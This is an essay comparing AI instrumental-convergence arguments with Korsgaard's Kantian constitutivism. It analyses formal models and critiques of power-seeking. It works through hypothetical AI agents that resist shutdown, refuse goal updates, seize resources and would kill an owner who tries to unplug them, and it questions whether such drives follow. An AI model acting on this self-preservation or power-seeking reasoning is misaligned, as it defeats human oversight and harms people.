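# Convergent instrumental drives and the constitutive aims of agency

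## What the two pictures say about agents

Instrumental convergence and constitutivism are two theories about what goal-directed agents have in common. Instrumental convergence comes from writing on artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argue that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Constitutivism comes from moral philosophy. Its most prominent defender, Christine Korsgaard, builds on Immanuel Kant to argue that anyone who acts is thereby committed to certain principles, including those of morality. Both theories make claims about what any agent must do, and these claims seem opposed.

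### Goals, utility and intelligence

In both literatures, an agent is something that acts to bring about ends. People are agents, and many accounts also include companies and some computer programs. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. If a woman saves money for a boat that she wants only for sailing, then sailing is a final goal, and the savings and the boat are instrumental goals. In this usage, a program "wants" a result if it picks its actions because they tend to produce that result, whether or not it feels anything.

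Economists have a standard way to write down how such an agent chooses when it cannot be sure what will happen. A *utility function*, u, assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest total. Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Suppose its utility is the number of grains it counts in a day. It can count 1,000 for certain on the near beach, or walk to a farther beach, where it will count 3,000 if the tide stays out and none if the tide comes in. If the two are equally likely, walking has an expected utility of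 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500, so the machine walks. If the tide has only a one in four chance of staying out, the expected utility of walking is 750, so the machine stays. The machine can use this calculation to choose a beach, but not to decide whether anyone should be counting sand.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something close to skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. He therefore argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because the two can vary separately, like positions along axes at right angles. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which agents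 are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about how well an agent can plan, and it leaves open whether the agent's goals are rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be a superb planner either way. Likewise, there might be moral truths that move every fully rational being who grasps them, and a powerful planner might be unable to grasp them. So a Kantian can call a ruthless superintelligence irrational without contradicting Bostrom.

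### The drives thesis

Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also argues that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification, a tendency that Bostrom calls *goal-content integrity*.

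Bostrom's version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's drives are similar, since a sufficiently capable planner ends up with them by working out what its goals require.

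### Constitutive aims

Constitutivists start from the question of what makes something an action. *Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein 2016) introduces the idea with a ladder. A ladder should have rungs because otherwise nobody could climb it. If someone then asks why people should be able to climb it, the only answer left is that this is what a ladder is for. Constitutivists hope that the nature of action can end the chain of "why" questions about what to do in the same way.

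In *Constitutivism*, Katsafanas defines an activity as *constitutively aiming* at a goal if and only if every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. In his example, two people who push chess pieces about to make pretty patterns are not playing chess, because neither aims at checkmate (or a draw). A real player may also have other aims, such as enjoying the evening or trying out a new strategy, and she can drop any of these and still be playing chess as long as she keeps the aim of checkmate.

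The difference between having such an aim and fulfilling it is easier to see with a house than with chess. Korsgaard's account, as Pauer-Studer (2017) reports it in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, is that the parts of a house are organised to provide shelter, so a shabby house that shelters people poorly is bad *as a house*. A fluorescent purple house may be ugly, but that is a fault by some other standard. A builder, too, can have the aim of providing shelter and fail to achieve it. According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, if shelter is constitutive of houses in Korsgaard's sense, nobody can try to build a house without trying to build something that gives shelter.

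If giving shelter is what makes something a house, then a structure that gives none is a heap of materials, not a bad house. Silverstein raises a parallel worry about action, that if conformity to a moral principle is what makes something an action, nobody could ever act wrongly. Korsgaard replies that being an action is a matter of degree, and that bad actions are defective ones. Silverstein objects that the worse an action is, the less the standard then applies to it.

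### Kant's two imperatives

Korsgaard takes the principles constitutive of action from Kant. A *hypothetical imperative* requires an agent to take the means to an end that it has. Korsgaard's example is that if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise. Someone who merely wishes to be healthy breaks no rule by not exercising, but someone who has made health his end and refuses every means to it is at odds with himself. He can resolve this by exercising or by giving up the end. Korsgaard adds that "You ought to exercise" binds only people with a suitable end, while the general rule to take the means to one's ends binds every rational agent, whatever its ends.

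The drives thesis has this if-then form too. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced his argument to the claim that if your goal is to play chess well, and you can't play when switched off, then you should try to stay switched on.

A *categorical imperative* is an unconditional command. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* gives its best-known form, the universal-law formula, which is to act only on a maxim that you could also will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, including both the act and its purpose, as in "I will exercise in order to be healthy". A person tests a maxim by imagining that everyone acts on it. One of Kant's cases is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone short of cash did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and a false promise would no longer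 get anyone a loan. The man therefore cannot rely on his false promise while also willing that everyone do the same.

Other maxims pass that test but fail a second one. They could hold universally without contradiction, but, as Pauer-Studer explains, no rational person would will to live in a world where they did. Another version of Kant's imperative, the *formula of humanity*, requires people to treat others as ends and never merely as means. This version introduces respect for others into the theory. Respect, in the sense at issue between the two theories, means treating other agents' ends and agency as limits on, or reasons for, one's own choices, whether or not this is useful to oneself.

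Hobbes and Locke tied morality to rationality before Kant did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, but they relied either on instrumental principles that serve desires or on special rational intuitions. Kant wanted a requirement of reason that doesn't depend on any desire. Korsgaard goes further and argues that conformity to both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative is constitutive of action, because an action must be effective and must also be the agent's own. As Garnett puts Korsgaard's conclusion, anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, including moral ones.

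### Three meanings of "must"

The sentence "any agent must take the means to its ends" can be read in three ways. It could report a *tendency* that holds across most goals and most circumstances, in which case a few exceptions would not refute it. It could state a *requirement of rationality*, so that an agent who neglects the means is making a mistake. Even very common exceptions would not refute this claim, just as widespread errors in long division do not refute arithmetic. Or it could state a *condition of being an agent*. This claim can have no exceptions, because something that never took any means to anything would have no ends, and so would not be an agent.

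The drives thesis is a claim about tendencies. Omohundro qualifies it with "unless" and Bostrom with "likely" and "wide range", and neither holds that a machine without the drives would fail to be an agent. Korsgaard makes two stronger claims about the categorical imperative, that reason requires conformity to it and that agency depends on it. Pauer-Studer, another Kantian, doesn't go as far. She thinks the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality as a practice, much as the rules of chess are constitutive of chess. On her view, someone who rejects it outright puts his standing as a *moral* agent at risk but may still be an agent.

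The two theories have more in common than the contrast suggests. Katsafanas calls the instrumental principle (take the means to your ends) the best candidate for a constitutive feature of agency, because to act is to bring something about, and that requires means. Omohundro and Bostrom also need agents to follow this principle, since the drives would not appear otherwise. Both sides therefore accept the hypothetical imperative in some form, but they disagree about whether agents who follow it are also committed to the categorical imperative. Kant himself thought they need not be. In a footnote that Korsgaard quotes and rejects, he describes a being who reasons perfectly well about how to satisfy its inclinations but never suspects that there is a moral law. Bostrom's sand-counter could be such a being.

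### Selection and its descendants

Neither theory was built to explain which agents survive. That question belongs to the study of selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions under which natural selection takes hold, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to artificial systems:

- *Variation.* Individuals differ. Many developers build many AI systems with different features.
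- *Inheritance.* Later generations receive characteristics from earlier ones, as when a developer copies a system or uses it to train the next.
- *Unequal growth.* Some variants spread faster than others.

A *lineage* is a line of agents in which each copies, builds or trains its successors. *Selected descendants* are the agents that remain after many generations in which some lineages outgrew others. Given enough time, a small difference in growth can make one lineage far larger than another, even if no agent in either wants this outcome. Suppose two lineages start at equal size, and the size of one relative to the other rises by 10 per cent every generation. After 50 generations it is about 117 times as large (1.1 to the power of 50) and makes up more than 99 per cent of the total.

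One objection is that people choose which AI systems to build, so the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) answers that this difference matters little, because when the market leaves a developer little choice but to pick the more competitive system, competition is doing the selecting. That seems right about the mechanism, but it doesn't settle how strong the effect is. The paper concedes that selection would be weak if adaptation were slow, if there were few distinct agents, or if they hardly competed.

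The two theories lead to different expectations about how selected descendants would treat everyone else. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, writes that if others have resources, a system will have a motive to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An agent with no other concerns would choose among these according to how much it would lose by each. He thinks prosocial terms in the utility function can counter such motives, but concern for others then has to come from the agent's final goals, which could have been different. If Korsgaard is right, an agent has grounds for respecting others because it is an agent, whatever its final goals.

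When cooperating benefits them, both kinds of agent will cooperate, and an observer could not tell them apart. The difference appears when a strong agent could take what a weak one has without losing anything or being found out. Omohundro's agent takes it, unless its utility function includes some regard for the weak one. Korsgaard's agent has a reason to hold back, but it may not act on that reason, and selection depends only on what agents do.

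## How self-preservation and resource acquisition follow from almost any goal

Omohundro explains his argument with a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. That goal doesn't include survival, money or other people, but he tries to show that the robot will care about all of them.

### The chess robot

If the robot's owner decides to unplug it, plans in which he succeeds have a very low expected utility, because an unplugged robot wins no games. The robot therefore prefers plans in which he fails. If it expects him to keep trying, it has a motive to kill him, and Omohundro points out that its utility function contains no penalty for murder. For the same reason, the robot has a motive to harden its body, keep backups in several places, and defend itself against intruders and liars. It might also copy itself, since losing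 one copy matters less when there are many. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

Suppose someone offers to reprogram the robot so that it also values checkers. The robot judges the offer by its current utility function, which counts only chess, and resists because it would play less chess after the change. A system may accept such a change when resisting would serve its current goals even less. A very poor system might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) adds a stranger exception. A system whose goal is for its own stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible does best by overwriting that function.

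Chess also takes computing power, and money would buy books and tutors, so the robot has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It would rather get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Efficiency matters for a similar reason, since a better search algorithm takes effort to develop once and then helps in every later game. The robot should also divide its resources so that an extra unit would add the same expected utility wherever it was used. If one more processor would win two extra games when used for openings but only one when used for endgames, the robot should move processors from endgames to openings until the gains are equal.

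The last drive is self-improvement. A machine that redesigns itself carelessly might change its goals by accident, so Omohundro expects it first to work out exactly what its goals are and then to look for irrational habits to remove. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could travel in circles forever without being better off. He doubts that barriers to self-modification would help much, because a machine that cannot edit its own code could build a second machine to run the improved version.

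The argument is easy to make for the chess robot because its only goal is to win as many games as possible. A robot whose only goal was to win one game this afternoon would have much less use for a bank's money.

### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom's version covers a wider range of goals and has more qualifications. In his convergence thesis, he claims that some instrumental values would help with many goals, "implying" that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Much of the later criticism concerns that inference.

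Bostrom lists five categories of instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. An agent whose goal extends into the future has reason to preserve itself, because it can usually help achieve the goal if it still exists. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is more fundamental, at least for software. A program that can copy itself exactly may have no reason to preserve any one copy, provided that something with the same goals carries on. It may still have reason to change its goals, for example to make its commitments credible to others or to save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that it rarely uses.

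Intelligence and technology also take resources to develop and maintain. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be intelligent itself. Once the larva of the sea squirt finds a suitable rock, it attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also have no use for a technology if developing it would use more resources than it would ever return.

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources. After making the paperclips, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. Suppose one more check would raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the check is worth 0.0009. The agent will make it if the downside is smaller than that and nothing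 better is available. A small downside, or a slight preference for leaving things alone, would stop it. Bostrom allows for this by limiting his claim about unlimited acquisition by such an agent to cases where acquiring resources has no relevant downside.

Bostrom's most expansive predictions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could send self-replicating probes across the reachable universe using little more than the resources needed to launch the first one. If an agent has rivals of similar power, they may already have taken everything within reach, and expansion may not be worthwhile. He says strategic considerations complicate such cases in ways nobody yet fully understands and may require important qualifications to his examples.

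### A toy case

An agent can have preferences about survival even when survival isn't part of its goal. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of nine others. Suppose also that each outcome's utility is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the ten outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best for 90 per cent of goals.

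But some goals can be completed. Suppose half of all goals concern a task that is already done, and agents with those goals don't care which of the ten outcomes follows. Staying on is then strictly better for 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of goals, shutdown is strictly better for 5 per cent, and the two are equally good for the other 50 per cent. Where one option is better, the ratio is still nine to one in favour of staying on, but 55 per cent of goals now give an agent no reason to resist shutdown.

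Resisting may also be costly. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying on costs an amount c, then the share of goals for which it is still better (leaving out the finished tasks) is

0.9 − c + 0.1c¹⁰

At a cost of 0.3 the share falls to about 60 per cent, and at 0.5 to about 40 per cent.

The agent also has to be able to choose among the nine outcomes. If staying on led to one of them at random, the agent would be comparing the average of nine utilities with a single utility. With the same even spread, the average is as likely to be lower than the single utility as higher, so staying on would be better for only half of all goals.

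### Two formal models

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

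They prove that such an agent is certain to take resources from a region to which it is indifferent if it can collect them without a lasting loss of its own resources, and if having them lets it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Building solar panels, for example, causes no lasting loss, because the panels eventually return the energy used to build them. Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose it can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If events in the region can change its utility by at most 20, every optimal strategy takes the resources. If they can change it by as much as 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone.

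"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives the example of a universe made of bits. An agent can permanently ruin a bit by burning it for one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. If it gives the region some weight, it turns the bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, anyone living there who liked the original pattern would lose it.

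Alexander Turner and colleagues take a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and later rewards count for less by a factor γ (gamma) per step. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

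R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the total discounted reward the agent gets from s onwards if it acts optimally, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Power therefore measures how well we should expect the agent to do from a state before we know its goal. In the toy case, with utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. A state from which the agent can move to any of the nine outcomes and stay there has a power of 0.9, because the best of nine such draws averages 0.9.

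The main theorems replace this average with a count. Take any goal that assigns ten different utilities to the ten outcomes, and shuffle the utilities. In nine shuffles out of ten, the highest utility lands on an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, then the first state is more powerful than the second in at least as many shuffles as the reverse. If the agent also cannot reach either set of futures any other way, moving towards the larger set is optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one. In the model, shutdown is usually a state that leads only to itself, so it tends to be optimal less often than staying on. The theorems don't cover resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend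 to accumulate them "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

Both models assume an agent that finds the best available plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, stands outside the universe it acts on, and accounts for other agents only by predicting the results of its own actions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results that assume discounted rewards, or particular rules about regions and resources, give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

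### More options, but not always more power

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what one could predict about a superintelligence whose desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to satisfy the agent, and that how much it would like one outcome gives no information about how much it would like another. He also lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone.

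Under these assumptions, an agent facing a one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But Gallow finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, more likely to make choices that allow further choices later, and, in many simple decisions, more likely to keep its desires than to change them. The toy case illustrates the second bias, because the agent has an even chance of preferring shutdown to any particular one of the nine outcomes but rarely prefers it to all of them.

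Gallow argues that a bias towards further choices need not be a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with playing and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan and sticks to it will probably play. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

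A defender could reply that in this game, having more choices requires accepting danger. Outside such games, a destroyed machine usually has no choices left, so it generally has to survive to keep its options open. That seems right to me about most situations, but it depends on facts about those situations, and Gallow's point is that the thesis needs such facts.

Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the thesis, in response to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In his model, an agent faces a finite decision tree and can rank the final outcomes in any way. He defines several notions of power and argues that each is, to some degree, a convergent instrumental goal. He also proves that no such notion can rank every pair of options when nobody knows what the agent wants.

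Which option is better can depend on the kind of goal an agent has. Suppose option A lets the agent choose between two outcomes, while option B gives it a 50 per cent chance to choose among nine others and otherwise leaves it with a tenth outcome. If the agent values only one of the twelve outcomes, B is better for ten of the twelve possible goals. If it instead dislikes only one outcome and likes the rest equally, A is never worse and sometimes better. Someone who didn't know which kind of goal the agent had could not predict which option it would choose.

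The problem largely disappears when one option offers nearly complete control. An option that guaranteed an agent any outcome it liked would serve it at least as well as any other option, whatever it wanted. If an option instead gives a 95 per cent chance of such control, the agent can expect at least 0.95 on a scale where its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and few alternatives will beat that. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This fits Bostrom's qualification about rivals, since an agent among equals seldom has such a chance.

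### From useful to pursued

An agent may never try to get something that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of his paper, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to build advanced technology.

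Thorstad makes this gap his main objection. He separates the claim that some things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Arguments about catastrophe need an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states. A state can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it also gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

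In these examples, another final goal restrains the agent. The chess robot has no such goal, so the objection doesn't undermine Omohundro's description of it. But the objection does show that the description can't simply be extended to agents with several final goals.

Thorstad also attacks the counting behind Turner and colleagues' theorems. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. In the toy case, replacing shutdown with 81 kinds of sheep-counting would reduce the share of goals that favour staying on from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. A defender will say that no sensible agent would treat these as 81 importantly different outcomes. Thorstad sympathises, but points out that defenders who say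 this give up the method of counting states. I think he is right, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Even without counting, having more control is never worse for an agent, provided it gives up nothing to get it.

He further objects that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Neither training nor upbringing works by shuffling values. Defenders can accept this and argue that training controls a system's values only imperfectly. Against this, Thorstad cites evidence including a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give every living person tumours for research. A system's actions during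 a task would be better evidence than what it says in a conversation.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a problem about reasons. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
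3. So, almost whatever its goals, such an agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second. It might mean raising the probability that the agent achieves its goal, or it might depend on how well the act fits the goal. He argues that accepting either account undermines the conclusion. In the milk delivery example, acquiring a continent's worth of steel doesn't make the milk more likely to arrive soon.

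Defenders can avoid the question of reasons. Omohundro's argument requires only the prediction that an agent will choose the act with the highest expected utility, and the toy case doesn't involve reasons. But defenders then have to compare acquiring resources, including the drawbacks, with everything else the agent could do, which is the comparison Gallow and Thorstad ask for.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

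Of Bostrom's five categories, Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible. In one of his examples, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. Even if it also cares whether its desires change, keeping them gives it two possible results to choose from instead of one. If each of the three results is equally likely to be its favorite, it will keep its desires with probability 2/3.

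*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation. On this view, abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it. Until the change, the agent may be doing everything the goal requires, and afterwards it cannot be neglecting a goal it no longer has. Kant's hypothetical imperative can also be satisfied by giving up the end.

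A defender can answer that the agent still has its old utility function when it decides whether to change. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays as it is and 500 if it accepts the checkers update. It will refuse, whatever we would say about its rationality after an update. I find this convincing for an agent that maximises expected utility over its whole future. But the argument doesn't show that a less far-sighted agent makes a mistake by letting its goals go, and it doesn't cover goals that drift without any decision by the agent. So a prediction that advanced agents will guard their goals depends on how closely they resemble Omohundro's maximiser.

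### Where other agents enter the calculation

Other agents can enter an expected utility calculation through the probabilities of outcomes, which they can affect, or through the agent's utility function, which can give value to what happens to them. The drives thesis is meant to hold for almost any final goal, so it assumes nothing about whether the agent values what happens to others. Its derivations include others only through their effects on what the agent can achieve. To the chess robot, its owner is a threat, its tutors are useful, and a shopkeeper who sells chess books is a trading partner. None of this involves hostility, and *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the danger as indifference rather than malice.

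Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, two of Omohundro's critics, expected trade to be enough to make powerful machines behave well, arguing that cooperation is itself useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that in their model this is true only while the agent gains more from cooperation than from force. They also consider the suggestion that a powerful agent would leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful elsewhere, and reply that it could take those resources and humanity's too. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and an agent with no concern for the people living there would pass this up only if collecting it used more resources than it yielded.

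Even an argument for kindness can have this form. Sharadin describes a common reading of Kant in which people have a duty to help others partly because anyone with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals. An agent that never expected to need help would lack this reason to help others.

Suppose trading with a neighbour has a utility of 100 for an agent. Seizing the neighbour's goods would have a utility of 150 if it succeeded and −200 if it failed, because the neighbour would retaliate. If the chance of success is 80 per cent, the expected utility of seizure is 0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 200 = 80, so the agent trades. If the neighbour grows weaker and the chance rises to 90 per cent, the expected utility rises to 115, and the agent seizes the goods.

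## How Korsgaard derives respect for others from the nature of action

The agent that seizes its neighbour's goods once its chance of success reaches 90 per cent makes no mistake about means and ends, but Korsgaard thinks it still acts badly. In her view, the standard it fails to meet comes from the nature of action, so it applies whatever the agent's utility function contains.

### The argument in steps

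Korsgaard's fullest statement is her book *Self-Constitution* (2009). As Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end.
2. A cause has to produce its effect, so you must take means to your end. This is the requirement of efficacy, and it gives the hypothetical imperative.
3. The cause must also be *you*, and not just some desire at work in you. So you need a principle for choosing which desires to act on, and you must regard that principle as your own. This is the requirement of autonomy.
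4. Someone who willed only for the single case would have no such principle. He would be nothing over and above each impulse as it came, a heap of impulses and no agent.
5. So you must will your maxims universally. If your end is a reason for your act now, it is a reason in every relevantly similar case. This is what Korsgaard means here by the categorical imperative.
6. The law you will in this way covers all rational beings, and not only your own desires or your own life.
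7. Reasons are *public*, meaning that their force can cross the boundaries between people. Your reasons are therefore reasons for me.
8. So anyone who acts is committed to the *moral law*, which permits only those maxims that every rational being could follow at once as part of a system of cooperation that works.

Korsgaard adds that nobody can opt out of acting, since choosing not to act is itself an action. But David Enoch has asked why anyone should mind being a "shmagent", a being much like an agent that lacks the supposed constitutive aim.

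The third step depends on a view of the human mind. A person who notices an impulse to run can ask whether to run, and the impulse alone no longer determines what she does. Korsgaard, like Plato, compares her to a state. In Garnett's example, a Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada is making it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, a desire that moves someone's body directly is just a force acting in her, but if she considers the desire and approves it, the action is hers.

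In a recent paper on Kant's attempts to prove that the moral law binds us, Korsgaard instead derives the categorical imperative from the idea of freedom. She imagines a device in your brain that determines everything you do today by controlling what you think. You decide to work, then think that the device made you decide this. You rebel and go shopping, then think that the device must have caused that too. Second-guessing the device never helps you decide, so you have to choose as if you were free. A will that chooses as if it were free cannot take its law from anything outside itself, but it still needs a law because it is a kind of cause. Korsgaard argues that the only law left is to act on principles whose universal form makes them laws.

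Kant thought the hypothetical imperative was much easier to explain than the categorical one, because people already desire their ends. Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake, because the reason to take the means comes from having decided on an end, not from desiring it. Someone with a duty to stay healthy would have a reason to exercise even if they didn't want to be healthy. She argues that both imperatives come from the fact that willing is a way of being a cause.

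Korsgaard says much less about other people in her recent paper. She writes that Kant still had to prove the connection between autonomy and morality, and she makes her own conclusion conditional on it. The missing proof, as she describes it, would show that the principles we ought to treat as laws are those we would take to be laws for *anyone in our circumstances*. Even with that proof, she would still need the seventh step.

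### Whether the instrumental principle can stand alone

Many philosophers would accept the first two steps and stop there. They think reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and they doubt that it requires anything else. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, argues that this position is incoherent, because reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends.

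Suppose a man decides on Monday to get fit, but on Tuesday he stays in bed. If his end is whatever he most wants at the moment, then on Tuesday his end is to stay in bed, and he achieves it. He could then fail to follow the instrumental principle only by misjudging the means, so the principle could never require him to get up. To say that he is failing at something, we have to hold that Monday's decision still gives him a reason to exercise. The instrumental principle can't be the source of that reason, because it applies only once he has an end. He must take his own decision as giving him a reason to pursue fitness, and so he relies on some further principle about which ends deserve pursuit.

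If this is right, defenders of the drives thesis rely on Korsgaard's view whenever they state the thesis as advice. Omohundro writes that a chess player should try to stay switched on. If this "should" expressed a requirement of reason, it would presuppose that the player has reason to play chess, whereas a prediction that the player will try to stay switched on would not.

The thesis may also borrow quite little. The argument requires some principle that gives ends authority, but it doesn't follow that the principle has to concern other people. The chess robot's utility function stays the same from day to day, and a principle that required it to win at chess would give it an end it could fail to serve, for instance by neglecting its openings. Korsgaard would reply that the robot needs some ground for accepting that principle, and that only its own autonomy could provide one. But then the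 case for respecting others depends on the rest of her argument, not on the instrumental principle.

*Against All Reason?* raises a more basic objection. A norm of taking the means to one's ends would have to require something that we could reasonably expect of agents and that they could fail to do. The paper surveys several versions, including Korsgaard's, and concludes that none meets both conditions. If there is no such norm, Korsgaard cannot use it to show that reason already gives us commands that don't depend on our desires.

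### Agents without principles

Garnett doubts the fourth step, about the heap of impulses. Korsgaard says that you can regard a choice as your own only if you identify with the principle behind it. Otherwise you would be watching your desires compete. But you might also avoid feeling like a spectator by identifying with a higher-order desire, such as a desire to act on your kinder impulses. Korsgaard could object that you can always step back from a desire and see it as one more force within you. Garnett replies that you can step back from a principle as well.

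He also denies that what an agent identifies with has to be general. In a case he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she finds that she can't, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She doesn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should do it again with another child. Her choice still seems to be an action, and very much her own.

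Korsgaard answers a similar worry by arguing that someone who wills only for the single case has nothing to identify with. He can say only "I am the one acting on the incentive I am acting on now", and he learns nothing about himself from that. Garnett points out that people can think of something as a member of a kind and still want only that particular thing. A child who wants his blanket knows that it is a blanket, but he won't accept another exactly like it.

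The mother's case shows that someone can make one unprincipled choice and still be an agent. It is harder to imagine a being that made every choice this way and could still plan, so Korsgaard may be right that agents need some general principles. But many agents would meet that requirement, including Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand.

### "Anyone in my position" and "your reasons"

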